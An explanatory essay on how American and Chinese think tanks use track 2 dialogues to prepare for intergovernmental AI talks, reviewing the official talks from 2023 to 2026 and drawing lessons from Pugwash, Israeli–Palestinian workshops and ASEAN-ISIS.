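# How think tanks prepare the ground for intergovernmental talks on AI

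## What are track 2 dialogues, and which official AI talks do they accompany?

A track 2 dialogue is a series of private meetings at which scholars, former officials and other experts from two or more countries discuss a subject that concerns their governments but do not speak for them. Think tanks (policy research institutes) organise many of these dialogues, and universities organise others. The practice goes back decades, and its subjects have included nuclear disarmament and climate change, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). American and Chinese institutes have held such meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2019. The organisers hope that officials will use the results when the governments negotiate, which for years looked like a distant prospect. Washington and Beijing first held official talks on AI in May 2024, let them lapse, and took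 the subject up again in 2026.

### Who is in the room

Track numbers classify talks by who takes part and in what capacity. Track 1 means official talks between governments, in which participants speak for their states. One example is the first American–Chinese meeting on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, two officials led the American side: the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy) and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation.

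In track 2, nobody has that authority. The broadest definition comes from *Topics for Track IIs*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank: non-governmental, informal and unofficial contacts between private citizens or groups of individuals. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) has a narrower definition that describes the AI dialogues better, contacts among "intellectual elites, particularly policy research experts". Xiao and Zhu both belong to the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and their example is CISS's own dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The two institutions began a joint project on AI and international security in 2019, initiated by Fu Ying, a Chinese ambassador, and John Allen, a retired general of the US Marine Corps. The two teams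 agree on venues, topics and participants between themselves and hold their in-person meetings in third countries. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Track 1.5 lies between the two. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) explain that track 1.5 brings officials together with experts from outside government, whereas in track 2 everyone attends unofficially. The border is not firm, and the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings come close to it. Their organisers call them track 2, yet Xiao and Zhu mention that the two institutes invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. If an observer joined the discussion, the session would fit Xu and Sun's description of track 1.5.

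Track 2 dialogues keep officials out, or at least quiet, for a practical reason. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy who took part in several track 2 discussions on AI in the summer of 2026, told NPR that people speak more candidly in them and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. However, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) made public the conclusions of four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing that October, the dialogue's eighth meeting.

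### What counts as a think tank

The term "think tank" describes the work an institute does, whoever owns or funds it. In the United States the best-known ones are private non-profit organisations, such as Brookings and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which also runs track 2 dialogues with Chinese counterparts. Private money pays for at least some of the AI work. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as funders of the meetings with Tsinghua.

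Chinese institutes are closer to the state, though to varying degrees. CISS, founded in November 2018, belongs to a public university. In a note at the end of *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, the Chinese edition of their report, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe the centre as a university think tank (*gaoxiao zhiku*) that takes on research projects for the ministries of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, whose scholars also write about AI talks with Washington, is a state academy. Other institutes belong to ministries or to the Communist Party.

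People in track 2 dialogues speak unofficially, but some of them know their government well. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs leads the Chinese side of a separate China-U.S. track 2 dialogue on AI, which met for the third time, by video, in February 2025. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* lists among the Chinese delegates Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, and Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. They took part as an adviser and a professor.

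American institutes also have ties to government, though more through careers than through ownership. Sarah Beran, whom NPR introduced in September 2026 as the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, had been the top China official on the National Security Council under President Joe Biden. Both the American and the Chinese institutes can be called think tanks because they do similar work. They analyse policy for people in government and receive foreign counterparts, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. They differ in how freely they can contradict those governments in public. A proposal from a Chinese institute may reflect official thinking or may be the writer's own, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which follows the Chinese debate for foreign readers, introduces a collection of expert opinions from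 May 2026 by cautioning that they are not official policy, though they help to shape the domestic debate.

### A stock built before anyone asks

Much of what think tanks do for governments is advice on request. A ministry commissions a study to answer a question, as in the CISS projects for three Chinese ministries. Researchers build a knowledge reserve, by contrast, before any official has asked for it. They guess which questions officials will one day face and develop analysis, an agreed vocabulary and foreign contacts in advance. The difference matters most when governments are not speaking to each other, because nobody then commissions preparation for talks that have not been scheduled.

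Chinese participants describe this purpose openly. In the Chinese edition of the CISS report, Sun Chenghao writes that track 2 exchanges help to accumulate "policy reserves" (*zhengce chubei*, 政策储备) and expert consensus for when the governments resume consultations. The English edition mentions the expert consensus but not the policy reserves. In the same volume, Qi Haotian of Peking University asks universities and think tanks to establish a basic body of knowledge about how AI affects military security and strategic stability, and to propose workable policies. In January 2025, when official talks had stopped, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian said in remarks quoted by China Daily that the government might not be ready to discuss the matter directly, but academics and think tanks "should go ahead and get ready for the future risks and challenges".

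Americans who attend the meetings make a similar case with more reservations. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told NPR that track 2 talks can buy time and "prepare the groundwork for new engagements", but that they need some government support on both sides and will not solve the largest problems alone. All of these people organise or attend dialogues. Their statements are good evidence of what the talks are for, but they do not show that any official has ever drawn on the talks.

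Xiao and Zhu's article of April 2024 shows how the approach differs from answering a ministry's question. Writing a few weeks before the Geneva meeting, they expected the governments to avoid military AI, partly because of its sensitivity and the coming American election. They wanted the experts to discuss it anyway and to work on slow tasks such as clarifying key terms, exploring the legal basis for cooperation and sorting weapons by their degree of autonomy. An adviser with a client would have had little reason to spend time on a topic that was not on the agenda. In November of that year the two presidents made a statement about AI and nuclear weapons. It is disputed whether the experts influenced the statement, but the topic reached the leaders sooner than Xiao and Zhu had thought likely.

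Some preparation falls between the two types. After the presidents agreed in November 2023 to hold talks, researchers at Tsinghua wrote an article that CSIS later translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. The article argues that the two sides agreed on some basic principles in defence, but would make more progress on the strains that AI puts on social governance and on its use against crime and terrorism. The researchers knew that a negotiation was coming and could write for it. People who build a reserve in the proper sense do not know this, so they risk preparing material that nobody ever needs.

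### The official talks, 2023 to 2026

The two countries have had few official contacts on AI, and several of these were meetings of leaders at which AI was one subject among many.

- In November 2023 Biden and China's President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xiao and Zhu recount.
- On 14 May 2024 the two delegations met in Geneva and, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), parted without decisions, deliverables or a joint statement.
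- In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society still counted in mid-2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.
- In October 2025, after President Donald Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, both governments said that they would pursue cooperation on AI, by the account of Xiao and colleagues.
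- In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
- On the weekend of 19–20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI together with trade in New York, a meeting that Bessent called "very successful" in CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).
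- During Xi's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September 2026 the two sides agreed in Washington on a standing AI dialogue and a channel for alerts about AI incidents, both of which appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).
- On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

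The record after Shenzhen is less clear. According to the Chinese text from September, the next exchange under the new dialogue would take place "in November 2026". The White House version, summarised by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, set it for some time by November and used Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence". No report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December, so the two presidents' hour together in Shenzhen may have served as the November exchange, or the session may be late. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

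The longest gap between dedicated talks in the list follows Geneva. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue on AI. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. According to Asia Society, this was because generalist diplomats and White House staff had run it without the backing of an institution that had both technical knowledge and authority over advanced AI.

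The unofficial meetings were more regular than the official ones. During the week of the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts were also meeting in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described their exchange as less known and "deeper-diving" than the official one. The People's Institute dialogue met in February 2025 and the National Committee's in October, both while the official channel was inactive. The Brookings–Tsinghua series had begun more than four years before Geneva and averaged about two rounds a year from 2019 to 2026. By the time Bessent and He met in September 2026, people outside both governments had spent far more hours on AI with their foreign counterparts than the governments had, though this doesn't show that the experts influenced the officials.

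## Why would governments need outside institutes to prepare for AI talks?

Most people who argue that governments need outside help with AI talks have themselves run or attended track 2 dialogues. A clear statement of their case is Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast conversation from July between R. David Edelman, who directs a project on technology and national security at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre. Both have served in government and both take part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, so they know the official side but also have a project to defend. Their conversation and the writings of other participants contain five claims:

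- Officials have no time for long studies.
- AI changes faster than governments can form positions on it.
- Experts stay with the subject while administrations change and diplomacy freezes.
- A government can try out an idea through experts and still disown it.
- Contacts between experts survive when official channels close.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and the evidence for them is uneven.

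### Time and speed

Edelman told Hass that people in government lack the time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies of every element", so they rely on outsiders to explore possible directions, including some that officials would not think of. Analysis by Asia Society offers some support for this. The organisation expected the US Treasury Secretary's small staff to struggle in 2026 to coordinate all the agencies that wanted a seat at the AI talks. It also said that China's foreign ministry has little technical capacity of its own and depends heavily on outside experts and think tanks.

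But an official with no time to write a 50-page study may have no time to read one either. Short papers, and people who can explain them, would help such an official more than a large archive. A shortage of time also doesn't justify track 2 in particular, since a busy ministry could hire a contractor or ask its intelligence service. Only the other claims could justify having the people who do this preparation talk to foreigners.

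Edelman admits that Americans have made a cliché of the complaint that technology outruns government, but he found it more significant to hear it from Beijing. Events in the spring of 2026 illustrate the problem better. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Trump administration had shown little interest in AI diplomacy with China until the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Within weeks, officials were quietly exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. A government that changes its position that quickly does not have time to build the expertise it needs first.

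### Continuity and contacts

The evidence for continuity is stronger. By the spring of 2024, Brookings' dialogue with Tsinghua had lasted through two American administrations and a pandemic, and it has since continued into a third administration. The official channel lacked that continuity. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". According to Asia Society, the State Department post whose holder co-led the American delegation in Geneva also disappeared in the transition.

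China's side of the talks also changed, without an election. Its foreign ministry led the delegation in Geneva, whereas the September 2026 talks took place within the two countries' trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This change shows that continuity has limited value, because an expert who has spent years getting to know people around the foreign ministry may know few trade negotiators. A dialogue that survives also preserves knowledge only among its participants, who still have to pass it on to each new set of officials.

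Unofficial contacts seem to outlast quarrels between governments. Xiao Qian writes in the report by Xiao and colleagues that scientists and policy experts from both countries kept talking quietly as relations worsened, including about loss of control over AI systems and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Samm Sacks told NPR that her meetings in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 were "very substantive", even though Washington was threatening sanctions around that time and accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. American officials have few contacts of this kind. Asia Society found that they had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international conferences that both attended. However, politics still affects unofficial meetings. Edelman said that the state of the wider relationship had been one of the main obstacles for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

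### Deniability

Edelman also values track 2 because it lets experts look for overlap between two countries' policies while the governments keep "total deniability". When an official makes a proposal, the other side learns something about that government's position and may treat the proposal as an opening offer. Critics at home can also attack it if it leaks. If a professor makes the proposal instead, the government can watch the reaction and then adopt the idea, change it or deny any connection with it.

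The best evidence comes from Sarah Beran, who worked on the National Security Council when direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries stopped in 2022. She told NPR that "we floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues" about the level and topics of resumed talks, and that officials then returned to formal channels to negotiate. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to restore the military dialogue. Beran's example does not concern AI, and the ideas came from the government. The experts provided a useful place to test them, but not the creative contribution that Edelman describes.

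Deniability works less well when listeners suspect that an institute speaks for its government, as they may with Chinese institutes. Deniability also makes the value of track 2 hard to prove, because a government that can disown an idea can also use it without saying where it came from.

### Consensus in the Chinese version

Sun Chenghao of CISS makes a similar argument, but his reason is political sensitivity rather than Edelman's concern about workload. Neither government will reveal much about its nuclear forces, so Sun thinks experts should continue discussions where officials cannot. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, he writes that think tanks, scholars and retired military officers can continue to discuss risk assessment, ethical norms and decisions in a crisis, and so build "expert consensus that can eventually support official talks". For example, he would extend the principle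 of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. Nobody has settled which systems those are, so he suggests that track 2 dialogues start work on the definition.

Edelman wants the experts to produce ideas from which governments can choose, but Sun wants them to agree first. If American and Chinese experts agree on a proposal, officials know that at least some informed people on both sides can accept it. But a dialogue that aims at a joint position may lose some of the candour that Sacks values in these meetings.

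### Why the Geneva meeting went badly

Hass cites the official meeting of May 2024 as an example of what happens without preparation. He called it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. He wants officials to align these expectations before they meet again.

Other accounts agree that the two sides talked past each other. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes this to the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while Beijing sent foreign policy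 experts who wanted the controls lifted. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, reported that in public statements a day later, American officials raised China's "misuse of AI", while Beijing objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, took "misuse" to mean things like surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

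The governments did prepare for the session, but their preparations did not produce a common agenda. China-US Focus reported months of preparations, and according to the South China Morning Post (2024), the governments had held several conversations about the agenda.

Think tanks had also warned them. In February 2024, Sun and Liu's *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* urged both governments to discuss promptly how the dialogue would work, what it would cover and who would negotiate. At the end of April, little more than two weeks before the meeting, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI*. It found that the governments had made "little progress" in defining the planned working group. It accurately predicted that China would want to complain about export controls and the United States about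 the use of AI in human rights abuses. It advised both to move quickly to subjects on which their interests coincided, but the article made no visible difference.

There are at least two other explanations of the failure. One is generalist staffing, which Asia Society also blames for the channel's end. Singer, however, describes the American team as technical experts. The delegation lists do not show which account is right. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the Commerce Department on the American side, and on the Chinese side the ministries for technology and industry and the internet regulator, along with the diplomats. Both countries sent officials from other agencies, but diplomats and White House staff were in charge.

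Sullivan's explanation is mistrust. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see any American initiative that involves limits on a capability as "a trap", and that their leaders felt much less urgency than Washington did. If this is right, better preparation might have changed little. Before the meeting, an American official had ruled out promoting any technical collaboration, according to the South China Morning Post, but China's representatives proposed joint research projects anyway, according to China-US Focus. They may have understood the American agenda and preferred their own.

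The Geneva case most strongly supports the claim about continuity, because the channel ended when the administration that opened it left office. It supports the claim about time less strongly. Officials still had no shared agenda six months after the presidents' agreement, but mistrust could explain that as easily as overwork. The meeting does not test the claim about deniability, and it offers little evidence about the speed of AI.

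It also cannot show that work by outside institutes makes official talks go better. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years before the Geneva meeting. Its ninth meeting took place in Munich on 18 February 2024, twelve weeks before Geneva, and Brookings published a list of subjects for the officials to take up. If analysis and contacts were enough, the Geneva meeting should have gone better than it did. Defenders of track 2 can say that it would have gone worse without the dialogue, which nobody can check, or that the officials did not use what the experts had prepared. Another possibility is that the experts prepared for the conversation they thought the governments should have. The list covers military AI, attacks on critical infrastructure, dangerous pathogens and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings), but not export controls, which the Chinese delegation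 kept raising.

### Governments have experts of their own

American agencies can already test advanced models in ways that no think tank can. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, has more expertise in such tests than any other part of the government, according to Asia Society. Five leading developers have agreed to let it evaluate their models. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have examined Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. Researchers without security clearances cannot repeat that work. China also has technical bodies, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in 2025 published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI.

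Supporters of outside preparation can reply that people who test models may not know how to negotiate about them. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who can commit the government are not the ones who understand the models. CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and its position in Washington is weak. The White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its evaluations. The nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does not test models itself. Asia Society nevertheless considers the experts around it the most likely source of the working-level knowledge and trust that an official channel will need. Some of them have signed joint statements on AI safety with Western scientists.

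This reply holds for knowledge of the other side, but much less for knowledge of the technology. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, found that the people who attend track 2 dialogues on AI are mostly foreign policy and military professionals, with very few technical experts or people from industry. Such a group can tell a negotiator how Beijing is likely to receive a proposal for testing models, but probably not whether the tests would work. Singer would have the government ask the companies that build the models about that, while bearing in mind that they have their own interests.

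### Stored analysis goes stale

In Munich the Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed the first six terms for a joint glossary, including lethality, unmanned systems and autonomous weapons. These terms suit a negotiation about drones. By July 2026, Hass thought the most pressing subjects for official talks were AI-assisted cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure, and Edelman added the danger that AI could help bioterrorists. Comparing how two governments define lethality does not help much with any of these.

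However, the Brookings article announcing the glossary also recommended official talks about AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and about AI that helps people develop dangerous pathogens. Those suggestions were still current two years later. A list of dangers that both countries face can stay useful for years, even though other parts of a knowledge reserve, such as estimates of what the best models can do, may be out of date within months.

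Knowledge of the other side's thinking also goes out of date. Scott Kennedy told NPR that the talks provide "a sort of road map" of viewpoints and likely reactions. A negotiator who relied on the record from 2024, however, would have expected Chinese counterparts to treat loss of control as a theoretical worry. In September 2026 Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in track 2 talks on military AI, told NPR that he was hearing Chinese participants say for the first time that AI was "too important not to have these dialogues". Singer noted that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had begun its own evaluations for extreme risks. The objection is therefore serious for anybody who hopes to build up a reserve of knowledge once and leave it until officials ask. It is weaker against dialogues that keep meeting and revise their work, though these need money and patience through years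 when officials may not be interested.

### Preparation cannot replace political will

Kennedy himself doubts that Track Two talks can make up for a lack of leadership. "Track Twos don't fill that vacuum", he told NPR in September 2026. The two years after Geneva support his view, since the experts kept meeting but the official AI dialogue did not resume. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win. Within days Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue. According to the newspaper, alarm over Mythos had revived the subject. Governments had not needed outside institutes to start the first dialogue either. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China*, Sullivan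 recalled that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared the proposal for the two presidents.

Supporters of track 2 can accept all of this. Edelman claims only that it may contribute better ideas than officials would otherwise have. His Brookings colleague Kyle Chan said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter, even if they begin modestly, because they carry a "green light from the top in China". Supporters can still argue that once leaders want to talk, prepared officials will get more out of it. Asia Society makes a similar point about government institutions, warning that an endorsement by leaders produces "a channel, not a process" if the staff and authority to follow it up are missing.

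Leaders are often only partly committed to talks. Sullivan believed that Xi was sincere in authorising the 2024 talks but expected them to develop slowly. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments were discussing safeguards while Trump rejected them in public. Even a well-prepared agenda can achieve little when leaders are so ambivalent. Preparation is most likely to succeed between the leaders' decision to hold talks and the first session. That period lasted six months before Geneva and about four months in 2026, so an institute that starts work only then has very little time.

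## What do earlier track 2 dialogues show about how ideas reach governments?

Long before there were talks about AI, researchers were asking whether officials use the work of unofficial experts. The cases they know best come from nuclear arms control, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and regional security in Asia. In each, some ideas or people moved from private meetings into official business. It is much harder to show that the governments would have acted differently without the meetings.

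### Theories of influence

Much of this research uses the term "epistemic community". Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, applies it to a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Having the same training is not enough, so economists who disagree about the causes of inflation do not form one epistemic community.

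Haas thinks such groups gain influence when leaders are uncertain. If a policy's success depends on what other states do, and nobody can fully foresee its consequences, leaders want someone to explain how the underlying process works. He distinguishes this knowledge from guesses about another government's intentions. Experts who have it can tell a government what its interests are, or point out features of the problem that help officials work out those interests themselves. Their influence lasts longer if they get posts in ministries and international secretariats.

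Haas thinks the balance of power between states still limits how far governments follow experts. One contributor to the special issue, John Ikenberry, studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, and concluded that expert agreement was possible only on matters far from political controversy. The contributors tried to isolate the experts' effect by comparing officials' beliefs over time, and countries where an expert group was active with countries where it was not. Later researchers mostly did less to isolate this effect. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that they had concentrated on groups of scientists and on single cases.

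Participants in a track 2 dialogue may disagree about almost everything when they first meet, so they do not start out as an epistemic community. From the 1970s Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran problem-solving workshops in which academics helped a few influential Israelis and Palestinians to analyse their conflict before looking for solutions. According to Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, the organisers of these workshops try to create a sense of common purpose and equality among the participants, however unequal the parties are outside. Kelman wanted the workshops to change the participants and to carry those changes into political life. He saw that these aims conflict, because people close to power can carry an idea further but are less free to change their minds.

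Ronald Fisher, a psychologist who also organised and studied such workshops, made "transfer" the usual name for Kelman's second aim. In *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (1997), he used it to describe how changed attitudes, or products such as a framework for negotiation, move from an unofficial meeting to the official side. They can reach leaders and negotiators directly, or indirectly through the bureaucracy and public opinion. In *Transfer 2.0* (2020), Çuhadar and Paffenholz argue that the concept also suits other ways outsiders take part in peace negotiations.

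Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, studied how government agencies use social research, though she did not study diplomacy. In articles of the late 1970s, she argued that officials seldom apply a specific finding to a decision. More often, concepts from research reach them gradually through colleagues, conferences and the press, and change what they regard as a problem. Weiss called this "enlightenment", but warned that poor and outdated findings spread in the same way as good ones. Officials influenced in this way often cannot name a single study they used.

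These theories call for different evidence. If ideas transfer as Fisher describes, there should be an identifiable proposal, or a participant who later joined a delegation. If an epistemic community has influenced officials, they should reason about causes as the experts do. Enlightenment may leave no evidence that a historian could find. It is probably a good description of what many track 2 dialogues do, but people who need to justify their meetings to a funder also have an incentive to claim it, because nobody can check.

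### Scientists and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their systems for destroying incoming nuclear missiles in flight. It allowed each country two such systems, one around its capital and one around a missile launch site, and in 1974 the two governments reduced this to one. The treaty remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

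The case against missile defence needed explaining because defence looks harmless. If one country can shoot down missiles, its rival's cheapest response is to build enough warheads to overwhelm the defence. Defences also make a crisis more dangerous. A country that strikes first has to stop only the missiles its enemy has left, so each side has a reason to attack first.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. Leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on specialists' theories and abstract models. American experts first developed their ideas among themselves, and those ideas then had to reach Moscow.

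One route was the Pugwash Conferences, meetings of scientists on nuclear dangers that began in 1957 with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. At the time, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear policy with each other. In *Unarmed forces*, Evangelista (1999) studied these contacts through Russian archives and interviews with people on both sides, and concluded that the contacts had significantly influenced Soviet policy. His evidence has limits. In 1994, while writing the book, he said that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of the conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

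In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani went through Evangelista's argument step by step to help philanthropists decide whether to fund track 2 dialogues. Evangelista argued that American scientists came to distrust missile defence and persuaded Soviet colleagues, who spoke to their leaders, and the leaders agreed to limits.

The evidence for persuasion is good. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two American scientists who met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. The physicist Frank von Hippel also dates an American proposal for a treaty to conversations with Soviet scientists in 1964. The large annual conferences were probably not enough. Rani thinks much of the persuasion happened at smaller meetings, which were possible only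 because scientists had come to know and trust each other at Pugwash. One of these smaller forums was the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, under the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The physicist Richard Garwin recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that it sometimes met at the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

The link from the scientists to the Soviet leadership is weaker. Scientists at Pugwash had personal and institutional connections to policymakers, including the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The government also watched the meetings. In 1967 a leading Soviet scientist argued at a conference for limits on missile defence while a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and the dispute attracted the leaders' attention. Soviet officials attended a session of Doty's group that December. Yet Rani found very little evidence that any scientist put the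 case to a leader directly. The Soviet government was so secretive that this may mean only that no record has survived.

Even if the scientists did reach Brezhnev, he had other reasons to sign the treaty. He wanted an arms control success with Washington, and his advisers may already have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case he was giving up little. American officials could also make the scientists' argument to their Soviet counterparts directly, before and during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced the treaty. Soviet negotiators did adopt the language of strategic stability, but perhaps only because it made a deal easier. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) adds that the treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at once, so they could favour it without accepting the scientists' theory.

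Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, Soviet leaders had lost faith in the technology and would have accepted limits anyway. In the other, some optimism remained, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. She nevertheless calls the case a "big win" for track 2 diplomacy. One reader of her evaluation objected that this verdict is hard to reconcile with the even odds, and the objection seems right. Admirers of the scientists usually claim more than the case supports, and sceptics accept less, but it does support saying that the scientists may have made the difference.

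The dialogue's success, if it was one, was to pass an existing idea from American experts to Soviet ones. The Americans arrived with the argument and spent years persuading the Soviet scientists of it. Rani found no sign that the two governments used Pugwash to tell each other about their missile defence plans, although von Hippel writes that scientists' discussions sometimes served as an informal "backchannel" for possible arms control initiatives.

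### Water and Jerusalem

Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, a study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, warns that most track 2 dialogues are nothing like the Oslo talks, which many people take as the model. At Oslo, private talks between Israelis and Palestinians in the early 1990s turned into a secret negotiation and then an agreement. Kaye distinguishes "hard" track 2, which helps governments to negotiate an agreement, from "soft" track 2, in which participants exchange views and information. An evaluator who expects every soft dialogue to end like Oslo will judge nearly all of them failures.

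In *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, Esra Çuhadar (2009) compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, some on water and some on Jerusalem. She separated effects on the negotiating process, such as what negotiators learn about a problem or the other side, from effects on the outcome, meaning the substance of agreements and policies. The initiatives affected the process more than the outcome.

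Çuhadar found that dialogues on water and on Jerusalem had a good deal in common, even though water is a more technical subject. Engineers can measure an aquifer, whereas the status of a holy city involves religion and sovereignty. In both sets of dialogues, the organisers relied mainly on influential participants, and what the participants learned helped negotiations in similar ways. She found successful transfer to an outcome only once, when the organisers carried out their strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and the political will existed. A technical subject does not guarantee any of these conditions.

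She also found that more people and ideas moved into the official negotiations from one side than from the other, an obstacle that organisers can easily overlook. When that happens, one delegation includes people who know the unofficial work and the other has to be told about it. The second delegation may then see a compromise that workshop participants regarded as shared as the other side's proposal.

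A comparison of four initiatives can't establish general laws, and few people have tried to test its lessons elsewhere. In *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton asked Israeli–Palestinian peace practitioners what had worked. The practitioners shared beliefs about the conditions that help transfer, but Çuhadar and Dayton write that these beliefs "have yet to be validated". The practitioners also did little planning for how their results would reach officials, which is surprising because their stated purpose was to influence politics.

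### Regional security in Asia

Southeast Asian institutes, unlike those in the Middle East, had a regular way to get ideas to ministers. In 1988 several research institutes formed ASEAN-ISIS, a network named after the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Many of its members had close ties to their foreign ministries. In June 1991 the network sent governments a memorandum proposing that ASEAN use its foreign ministers' annual meeting with outside powers to discuss security, a subject ASEAN had avoided. ASEAN's leaders endorsed such discussions in January 1992, and the ASEAN Regional Forum, an official body for security talks across the Asia-Pacific, began work in 1994.

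A second network, the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), followed in 1993. It covers a wider region and lets officials attend in a private capacity. CSCAP came too late to have inspired the forum, so it has influenced the forum mainly through the studies and memoranda it prepares for it.

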